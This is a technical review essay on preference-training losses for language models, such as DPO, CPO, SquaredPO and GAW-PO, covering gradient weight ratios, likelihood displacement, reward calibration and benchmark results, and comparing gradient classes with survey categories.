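An intervention is a better test of cause than a comparison of nine losses that differ in many ways. Chen and colleagues designed one, called reward calibration, which keeps the loss, the data and the starting model but adjusts the two weights during training. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the two log-probabilities for a batch, and the loss's chosen and rejected weights from its formula.
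2. Measure the lengths of the chosen and rejected gradients.
3. Divide the rejected length by the chosen length. This gives the target ratio r*, the center of the band. The loss's own ratio is r = d_w/d_l.
4. Calculate α = √(r*/r), multiply the chosen weight by α and divide the rejected weight by α.
5. Take an ordinary training step with the new weights.

The new ratio is α²·r, which equals r*. In code, the method replaces each log-probability with an expression that has the same value but a rescaled derivative, so the value of the loss doesn't change. Because single batches are noisy, the method uses running averages of the logarithms of the weights and lengths. It increased training time by about 4 per cent for Mistral-7B and nearly 20 per cent for Pythia-410M.

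In the earlier example, the pair's gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5, the overlap is 0.8, and the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. The target ratio is 1.5. For DPO, α is 1.22, and for CPO (with β at 0.1 and λ at 1) it is 0.27.

| Loss | Chosen and rejected weights | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.050 and 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.053 |
| DPO, calibrated | 0.061 and 0.041 | +0.012 | −0.018 |
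| CPO | 1.050 and 0.050 | +0.990 | +1.148 |
| CPO, calibrated | 0.281 and 0.187 | +0.056 | −0.084 |

After calibration, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls under both losses. The two calibrated updates point in the same direction, but CPO's is 4.6 times as long. Calibrated updates from any losses with positive weights also share a direction, as do uncalibrated updates from pure-margin losses. Perfect calibration would therefore remove most of the difference between preference losses. The losses would still differ in step length and in how they spread weight over different pairs.

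DPO gives up some speed, since its margin grows by 0.031 per step in this example instead of 0.043.

In the real runs, calibration usually had the intended effect. It moved the ratio into the band, raising it under DPO on Pythia-2.8B and lowering it under CPO. Both runs then spent more of training with the chosen log-probability steady or rising while the rejected one fell. Chen and colleagues report similar shifts for most losses on Pythia-410M and Mistral-7B, and a steadier chosen log-probability for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

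This is good evidence that the weights cause the direction, especially because the correction works from both sides. It also fits a small experiment by Cho and colleagues, in which adding a chosen-likelihood term to DPO made the chosen log-probability rise instead of fall.

The control isn't perfect, since Mistral-7B still had short joint falls under calibrated CPO. This may be because Chen and colleagues limit the correction to keep the new ratio within the band but center that band on the smoothed gradient lengths, so the current batch's ratio can still be outside it.

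### A loss that reduces displacement by stopping early

A smaller fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't have to come from a better ratio. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* derived its loss, SquaredPO, from the conditions under which an ideal solution would avoid displacement, and not from gradients. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β·e^(−Δ_w)·Δ_w − β·e^(−Δ_l)·Δ_l),

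where Δ_w and Δ_l are again the changes in the two log-probabilities since the reference model. It resembles DPO with a separate β for each response, which grows as that response loses probability. The paper argues that a larger β holds a falling chosen response closer to the reference model.

Differentiating the loss gives a weight ratio of e^(−m)·(1 − Δ_w)/(1 − Δ_l), where m is the margin. The ratio starts at 1, as DPO's does. If the rejected log-probability then falls by 2 while the chosen one stays the same, the ratio drops to 0.045. The growing β increases the weight on each response as it falls, but the rejected response has usually fallen further, so its weight increases more. Based on this ratio, SquaredPO should be even more likely than DPO to lower the chosen response's probability.

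Under SquaredPO, the chosen responses lost probability, as expected from the ratio, but much less than under DPO. The size of the weights probably explains the difference. The experiments used a β of 0.01. If the chosen log-probability has fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6, DPO's weights are 0.0049, almost unchanged from their starting value of 0.005, while both of SquaredPO's are below a billionth. At that point SquaredPO has almost stopped training on the pair, while DPO is still training on it almost as strongly as at the start.

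The paper's results for individual responses fit this account. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR for four passes through the data. Among the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass under DPO, 99.63 per cent kept losing probability in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21 per cent. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57 per cent under DPO and 1.64 per cent under SquaredPO.

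The ratio helps determine which direction the chosen response moves, and the rate at which the weights shrink helps determine how far. A classification based only on the ratio would rank DPO above SquaredPO, so a developer worried about displacement would pick the wrong loss.

### Scores after reward calibration

Chen and colleagues also tested whether calibrated models do better on benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with up to ten options per question, and ARC tests school science, usually with four. BBH and MUSR test reasoning, while MATH and GSM8K require the model to work out an answer. The largest gains came on Mistral-7B, where calibration raised the average score by 12.18 points for DPO and 19.81 for DDRO.

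| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MUSR | ARC | MATH | GSM8K | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 30.23 | 44.68 | 41.93 | 60.32 | 2.92 | 36.69 | 36.13 |
| DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 41.53 | 22.70 | 2.93 | 37.60 | 24.26 |
| DPO, calibrated | 30.31 | 44.83 | 41.67 | 60.92 | 2.70 | 38.21 | 36.44 |
| DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 35.71 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.53 |
| DDRO, calibrated | 30.26 | 44.78 | 41.40 | 60.84 | 2.63 | 38.13 | 36.34 |

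The uncalibrated DPO model scored close to chance on MMLU-Pro and ARC. The uncalibrated DDRO model had the same scores, to the second decimal place, on both tests and on BBH. Models trained with different losses should not match this closely on three tests, but they would if both gave the same fixed answer to every question, such as always picking the first option.

The DDRO model also solved no mathematics problems, so it had collapsed, and calibration prevented the collapse. The DPO model, however, scored slightly above the baseline on GSM8K, which a collapsed model could not have done. A fault in the evaluation may therefore explain its other scores better than a fault in the training. The three suspicious tests account for 12.10 of the 12.18 points that DPO gained.

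Chen and colleagues suggest that calibration helps most when training is unstable. When they trained for two passes instead of one, the uncalibrated DPO model scored 36.84 and the calibrated one 36.93. Before calibration, the other five losses on Mistral-7B ended within 0.3 points of the baseline, and calibration changed their averages by between −0.05 and +0.39. Preference training had hardly affected these scores, so they are weak evidence about whether a better direction helps.

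On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration changed the average by less than half a point for six of the seven losses, while DIL-BCE gained 1.33 points. This fits poorly with the idea that the gains come from a better direction, because DIL-BCE's log-probabilities were already fairly stable on this model and calibration affected them less than it affected DPO's, yet DPO gained only 0.48 points.

Pythia-2.8B gives the most informative comparison. The table shows the average over MMLU-Pro, BBH, MUSR and ARC, in order of the uncalibrated score.

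| Loss | Uncalibrated | Calibrated | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 26.54 | 28.84 | +2.30 |
| IPO | 26.70 | 28.98 | +2.28 |
| DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 | +1.86 |
| TI-DPO | 27.13 | 28.44 | +1.31 |
| DIL-LSIF | 27.36 | 28.78 | +1.42 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.30 | 28.72 | +0.42 |
| DIL-UKL | 28.30 | 28.55 | +0.25 |
| CPO | 29.17 | 29.53 | +0.36 |
| DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 | −1.35 |

The four losses whose ratios often fell below the band had the four lowest uncalibrated scores. Calibration raised all four scores and narrowed the gap between the best and worst losses from 3.09 points to 1.25, as we would expect if the calibrated losses are nearly identical. DPO's gain doesn't seem to be a fluke. Chen and colleagues repeated the calibrated run with five amounts of smoothing, and the average was between 28.43 and 28.95 each time.

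The best results fit the theory less well. CPO and DDRO had the two best uncalibrated scores, and neither stayed reliably inside the band. Uncalibrated DDRO had the best score in the table, and bringing it into the band made its score worse. On this model, falling below the band seems to have been harmful, but leaving it altogether does not.

The starting model may explain this. Pythia-2.8B is small and old, and the chosen responses in UltraFeedback are probably much better than its own, so almost anything that makes them more likely could help. Pythia's learning rate was also more than 300 times Mistral's, so the choice of loss could affect the results far more.

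Calibration also helped in open-ended chat. On AlpacaEval 2, judged by DeepSeek V3.2, the calibrated DPO version of Pythia-2.8B had a length-controlled win rate of 70.56 per cent against the baseline. The rate for DIL-BCE, which needed less correction, was 51.43 per cent. This is the paper's best support for the claim that a better direction makes a better model, although it comes from one small model.

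### Weighting the rejected tokens

*GAW-PO*, from October 2026, tests a finer adjustment that weights each rejected token separately. Rejected responses often contain correct material, and lowering its probability can also lower the probability of the chosen response through the cross term in the one-step equation. GAW-PO reduces the penalty on the tokens that contribute most to that term.

Before training, the method calculates two inner products for each rejected token's gradient, one with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair and one with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset. It first rescales the chosen tokens' gradients so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate. The larger of the two inner products is the token's score s. The token's weight is σ(−s/s_max), where s_max is the largest absolute score in the response. The weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73,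 and tokens whose gradients point in the same direction as the chosen response's get the smallest weights. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. The calculation took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the same weights can be reused for many runs.

The paper reports results for a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 209,000 pairs and tested on 11 benchmarks, with three runs for each. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO averaged 41.02. The comparison favours GAW-PO because its learning rate was five times DPO's.

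A second experiment used the higher learning rate for both methods and varied β. The two performed about equally well when β was large. DPO performed best with β near 0.02 and worsened rapidly below that, losing almost all of its ability by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached its highest average, 47.82, at 0.002. With a small β, the weights shrink very slowly as the margin grows. At 0.002, a pair still has more than half its starting weight when its margin reaches 500, so DPO can keep pushing both responses down for a very long time.

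Since every weight is below 1, GAW-PO also weakens the overall push against the rejected response. The paper includes two controls, trained with β at 0.002, to separate this effect from the effect of which tokens get lower weights. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average under GAW-PO, and the other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1. The table also includes a variant that compares tokens with the average gradients of two clusters of chosen responses instead of one overall average.

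| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| GAW-PO, two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 |

The uniform control is the cleanest test of the weight ratio in any of these papers, although the paper didn't design it for that purpose. It multiplies the rejected log-probability in DPO by 0.489, which raises the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight from 1 to 2.04 and changes nothing else. Instead of a ruined model, training then produced one that scored 45.73, well above the 41.02 that DPO achieved at its standard settings.

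Choosing the right tokens added another 2.09 points, but more than half of that came from HumanEval+. The average advantage on the other ten benchmarks was 1 point. The two-cluster variant, which also uses gradients to choose its weights, lost nearly all of the advantage on HumanEval+. Weighting individual tokens therefore seems to add a real benefit here, but a less reliable one than raising the ratio.

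*GAW-PO* reports benchmark scores but not the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. It shows that changing the weights can rescue a model, but not whether this works by keeping the chosen responses' log-probabilities from falling.

### When a better direction pays off

SquaredPO's experiments measured both displacement and quality. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each trained model's summaries with those from the model before training. The paper also tested χPO, an earlier loss that the paper's theory places between DPO and SquaredPO in resistance to displacement. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

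| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

After four passes over the training data, the three losses ranked in the order the theory suggests, and DPO's model was much worse than the one it started from. After one pass the order was reversed, although the differences were within the margin of error. Chat benchmark scores after one pass were also nearly equal. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 29.6 per cent for DPO and 29.2 per cent for SquaredPO, even though DPO had already lowered the probabilities of chosen responses more.

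SquaredPO never won more than 51 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. A loss whose weights vanish early keeps a model close to where it started, which limits both the damage training can do and what the model can learn. After one pass, DPO's model was at least as good as SquaredPO's after four. SquaredPO's settings were not tuned, so it may do better with others.

In *GAW-PO* and the SquaredPO experiments, better-controlled weights made a large difference when training was long or aggressive enough for DPO to severely degrade the model, and a small one in ordinary runs. Won and colleagues' results with DPO-PG are a reason for caution even about the small gains, because the method prevented displacement but still usually did worse than DPO on open-ended questions.

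## Gradient classes and survey categories on the same failures

Survey categories and gradient classes both imply something about when preference training will go wrong, so we can compare them one failure at a time.

### Falling chosen probability

In their introduction, Raheja and Pochhi attribute likelihood displacement to the limits of offline data. In the gradient account, the causes are instead the loss's weights and the overlap between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses.

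These explanations imply different results when a model trains on its own responses. If offline data is the cause, training this way should be safer, but if the weights and the overlap are the cause, the problem should remain. It could even get worse, because two samples from the same model are often alike.

Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment favours the gradient account. The probability of chosen responses fell when the model itself had written both responses in each pair, and rose when various other models had written them.

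This isn't a conclusive refutation. Razin and colleagues sampled the pairs once and kept them fixed, so after the first update the pairs came from an earlier version of the model. Raheja and Pochhi also classify DPO as offline, so by their definition all of the experiment's data was offline. The two datasets may also have differed in how similar the paired responses were.

A cleaner test needs fresh responses from the current model. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran one in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, using GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. For each remaining problem, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update so that the answers could not become out of date, and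 measured the average change in the correct answers' log-probability.

Correct answers lost probability on a substantial share of problems in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and barely gained any on many problems in two small Qwen models. When Deng and colleagues stopped penalizing incorrect answers, the correct ones gained much more, although one of the Qwen models then did 1.3 per cent worse on average after full training. Correct answers gained least on problems where an answer marked incorrect was nearly right, or was right but in the wrong format.

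GRPO's weights help explain this. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, each correct answer has weight (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and each incorrect one has p/√(p(1 − p)). The total upward and downward weights are therefore always equal, much as DPO's two weights are. With two correct answers out of eight, for example, the weights are 1.73 and 0.58, and each group totals 3.46. Deng and colleagues also reduced the problem without changing how they sampled answers. They weakened the push against the tokens that did most to hold the correct answers back.

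This experiment used GRPO rather than DPO and covered a single update, so it can't show what happens over a whole run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links the same effect to collapse in longer online training of a model that uses a search engine. In one of its two case studies, the incorrect attempt was longer and less probable than the correct one. Longer, less probable attempts tend to have larger gradients, which raise the band's lower edge.

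Offline data may still make displacement worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model generates new rejected responses throughout training. It proves that this version is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the average of ∇z over responses sampled from the current model is zero. If all the rejected responses were sampled this way and had the same weight, their gradient terms would cancel on average, leaving only the chosen response's term. This cancellation doesn't apply to samples from earlier versions of the model, or to Deng and colleagues' incorrect answers, which include only outputs that failed a check.

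*3D-Properties* (2024) also found a milder problem in a toy model when the chosen and rejected responses were both typical of the model's own output. The best response reached a probability of about 0.6, and little probability moved to responses outside the data.

Displacement can therefore occur without offline data, but offline data probably contributes to it. The gradient account fits both findings, because the data affects the gradients' lengths and overlap.

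Another survey axis, the divergence from the reference model, predicts displacement better than the offline label does. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* shows that the DPO loss is also consistent with an optimization problem that penalizes drift only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimal solution lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the chosen one, to at most a fraction c of its reference probability, where c is the ratio at which the penalty function f has its minimum.

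The value of c is 1/e, or 0.37, for DPO, 0.57 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO. Ranking the losses by c matches the order in which they preserved summary quality over four passes through the data, whereas ranking them by weight ratio wrongly makes SquaredPO look riskier than DPO. The surveys don't use c. Liu and colleagues divide divergences into those that help diversity and those that help generalization.

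### Rising rejected probability

Neither survey has a heading for a rise in the rejected response's probability. Raheja and Pochhi's table lists six other failures. Liu and colleagues define likelihood collapse as a fall in the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Their heading for safety constraints includes methods that make unsafe outputs less likely, but it doesn't help predict which losses would make those outputs more likely.

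According to the gradient account, the chosen and rejected responses both become more probable when the ratio is above the band, as Chen and colleagues observed with CPO. CPO's ratio is high because of its chosen-likelihood term, which is also a common remedy for likelihood collapse. If a developer's rejected responses are unsafe, following the surveys' advice on collapse could therefore make those responses more probable.

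The formula alone doesn't predict every case, since DPO has also raised both probabilities in one run.

### Longer answers

The surveys cover length bias better. Raheja and Pochhi attribute it to raters and reward models that prefer longer responses even when quality is equal, and they recommend length normalization. Liu and colleagues list three kinds of remedy: penalizing length, dividing by it, and sampling tokens so that both responses contribute equally.

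DPO gives every token in a response the full gradient weight, so if training raises each token's log-probability by 0.05, a 200-token chosen response adds 10 to the margin and a 100-token one adds 5. SimPO divides the weight by the number of tokens, which removes the longer response's advantage. But the length of a model's answers also depends on text outside the training pairs, so the weights aren't enough to predict how much longer its answers will become.

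The weight ratio also fails to distinguish R-DPO, which was designed to control length, from DPO. Suppose β is 0.1, the length coefficient α is 0.01 and training has just begun. Both of R-DPO's weights are 0.027 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.073 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The ratio is 1 in both cases, as it is for DPO, because R-DPO works by shifting weight from some pairs to others. Its purpose is immediately clear from the surveys' length headings.

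However, the gradient account suggests a possible side effect of SimPO. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SimPO's ratio is 0.5. If a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, the center of the band is also 0.5, which is ideal. If it instead grows with the square root of length, the center is 0.71, and at an overlap of 0.8 the band runs from 0.57 to 0.88. SimPO's ratio is then below the band, so the remedy for long answers would lower the chosen response's probability.

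### Overfitting to one-sided preferences

If every rater prefers the same response, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward, and DPO keeps pushing the margin wider without limit. According to both surveys, IPO avoids this kind of overfitting. Raheja and Pochhi's preference-model axis separates DPO from IPO.

The weights lead to the same conclusion, because DPO's never reach zero, while IPO's change sign at its target margin. They also show where each loss stops when raters disagree. Suppose β is 0.1 and raters compare the same two responses many times.

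| Share of raters who prefer the first response | Margin at which DPO settles | Margin at which IPO settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 per cent | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99 per cent | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100 per cent | No limit | 5.0 |

DPO and IPO both have a ratio of 1, so a gradient classification can separate them only by how their weights behave at large margins. Comparing the weights there also shows that SLiC-HF's comparison term stops at a finite target, even though SLiC-HF was not designed around a new preference model.

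There is little evidence that this matters in practice. In Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, IPO's average was within half a point of DPO's for all four starting models. Those benchmarks don't isolate one-sided preferences, and the common version of IPO that averages over tokens may never reach its target.

### Noisy labels and disagreeing raters

The weights are computed as if every label were correct. If a rater mistakenly marks the worse response as chosen, the loss pushes its probability up just as it would for a better response.

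The weights show how strongly a loss pushes the model to change when it ranks a pair against its label. At a margin of −50, with β at 0.1, DPO's weights are 0.099, about twice their starting value, while IPO's are 110, 11 times their starting value. A few mislabelled pairs could therefore dominate an IPO batch. But a correctly labelled pair that the model also ranks wrongly by that margin has the same weights, so the weights can't be used to identify mislabelled pairs.

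The methods that Liu and colleagues list under noise use raters' confidence, or how unlikely a response is under a separate model, to find suspicious labels and then correct them or give them less weight. Liu and colleagues also cite an analysis in which more noise made preference training generalize less well.

Disagreement between raters is harder to detect. If the first response wins 80 per cent of comparisons, DPO settles at a margin of 13.9 whether a fifth of the raters prefer the second response or every rater chooses it by mistake a fifth of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves the general rule that DPO makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the model. Two groups of raters therefore have the same effect if the response's average chance of winning is the same in both.

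Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, however much pairwise data is available. Liu and colleagues list methods that fit several types of preference or protect the group that the model serves worst. Here, the surveys' categories point a developer to a change in the data or the objective, and adjusting the two weights cannot replace that change.

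### Cyclic preferences

Raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because a different quality matters in each comparison. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, since A's reward would have to be higher than itself.

Suppose DPO trains on all three pairs equally, with β at 0.1. Each pair has ordinary weights on its own, but each response is chosen once and rejected once, so its pushes of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel. The model doesn't change, even if it started with a probability of 0.9 on A.

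Raheja and Pochhi address this problem directly under the preference-model axis, where they describe Nash learning. This method looks for a model whose responses do at least as well as any other model's in direct comparisons. For this cycle, that model gives A, B and C equal probability. They cite only theoretical support, including an algorithm that provably converges to such a solution, and don't say how often cycles this strong occur in real preference data.

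### Responses missing from the data

A preference dataset usually has two responses to each prompt, but the model could write countless others, and the gradient weights on the chosen and rejected responses don't determine how the probabilities of those others change.

Raheja and Pochhi address this failure under their data axis, using a theorem about coverage. To be sure of finding the best model, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the responses of every model that training could produce. Online reinforcement learning needs only data that cover the best model's responses, because it can generate and test the rest. Raheja and Pochhi use this theorem to explain why PPO has beaten DPO when the preference data lacked variety.

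*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by considering bad responses that are missing from a fixed dataset. Training never pushes the probability of such a response down, so it can keep probability that the best response should have. Sampling from the current model makes the bad response likely to appear in the data eventually.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* finds that the probability of a missing response doesn't change in its idealized setting. Real models share parameters between responses, so the probabilities of missing responses do change, as that of "Yes" did when models learned to prefer "No" to "Never". The data axis correctly identifies missing responses as a risk, but it doesn't predict which of them will gain probability.

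### The predictions side by side

| Failure | Survey categories in advance | Gradient account in advance | What was observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen probability falls | Offline data is the risk; some divergences permit it | Weight ratio below the band | Happened with fixed samples from the model itself, and with fresh samples in some GRPO updates |
| Rejected probability rises | No heading | Weight ratio above the band | Happened with CPO on two models, and once with DPO |
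| Answers grow longer | Biased preferences; penalize or normalize length | Dividing by length removes the extra push from longer responses | Surveys report longer answers after DPO |
| Overfitting to one-sided preferences | Bradley–Terry is the risk; use IPO | DPO's weights never reach zero; IPO's do, then reverse | IPO and DPO score about the same on general benchmarks |
| Noisy labels | Find, correct or down-weight suspicious labels | Size of the reaction to a mistake, but not which labels are wrong | More noise, worse generalization in a cited analysis |
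| Raters disagree | Pairs can't identify types of rater | Nothing | Supported by proof |
| Preferences form a cycle | No reward fits; use Nash learning | Nothing from any single pair | Supported by proof |
| Good responses are missing | Offline methods need broader data | Nothing | Supported by proof; PPO has beaten DPO on less varied data |

The gradient account is more precise about the two responses in a pair, but the survey categories are more useful when the problem is in the labels or in what the dataset leaves out. Much of the evidence for the survey categories is theorems about ideal solutions, and nobody has tested these theorems as directly as Chen and colleagues tested the band.

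### Well-tuned losses often score alike

None of these studies directly compares the two kinds of classification. Such a test would record the predictions each makes for some new losses, train models with those losses, and count which predictions were correct.

The closest study is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which compares the benchmark scores of models trained with eight losses. They started each loss from a fine-tuned model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. They also removed the separate fine-tuning term from ORPO and a similar loss, ASFT, so that all eight followed the same procedure.

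A three-billion-parameter Llama model won between 90.2 and 92.6 per cent of summary comparisons when trained with any of the eight losses except ASFT, which gave 87.2 per cent. The model's scores on chat benchmarks were also too close to separate the losses reliably. When tuned losses perform this similarly, no classification can predict much about their scores.

Gorbatovski and colleagues did find differences with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They divided the losses into pairwise ones, which depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, and pointwise ones, which treat each response separately. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, the four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) scored from 19.0 to 21.5, and the four pointwise ones scored from 13.5 to 17.3. The two groups' results did not overlap with Mistral-7B either.

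This division is close to the one between entangled and disentangled losses. Cal-DPO is an exception because it counts as pointwise but also has a margin term that ties its weights together. The entangled losses did better, which counts against the expectation that disentangled losses produce better models because they more often protect the chosen response.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on moving both scores for a prompt up or down together. Pairwise losses don't directly encourage this, because they push the two scores in opposite directions with equal strength. This explanation relies on gradient weights, measured on whichever score the loss uses. But Liu and colleagues' survey also distinguishes pairwise from pointwise, under feedback, so the result doesn't support one kind of classification over the other, and neither kind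 had yielded a prediction of which group would score higher.

### Replace, supplement or diagnose

The best argument for replacing survey categories with gradient classes is that anyone can calculate a new loss's gradient weights from its formula. Developers can also use these weights to identify bad advice, such as using the original IPO to make a falling chosen probability rise. But the weights don't reveal cyclic preferences or poor coverage, which can matter more than the loss. Raheja and Pochhi cite a comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8 per cent, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5 per cent.

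The gradient account can predict some behavior without a training run, such as the rise in chosen log-probabilities under CPO or the reversal of IPO's weights past its target. For losses with a ratio near 1, such as DPO, it is useful mostly as a diagnostic during training, because the formula doesn't determine which way the log-probabilities move.

The evidence therefore best supports using gradient classes as a supplement to survey categories. A survey table could add columns for the weight ratio, whether the weights are tied, and how they change as the margin grows. A developer could check the data first, use these columns to narrow down the losses, and measure gradients only if the ratio leaves the direction uncertain.
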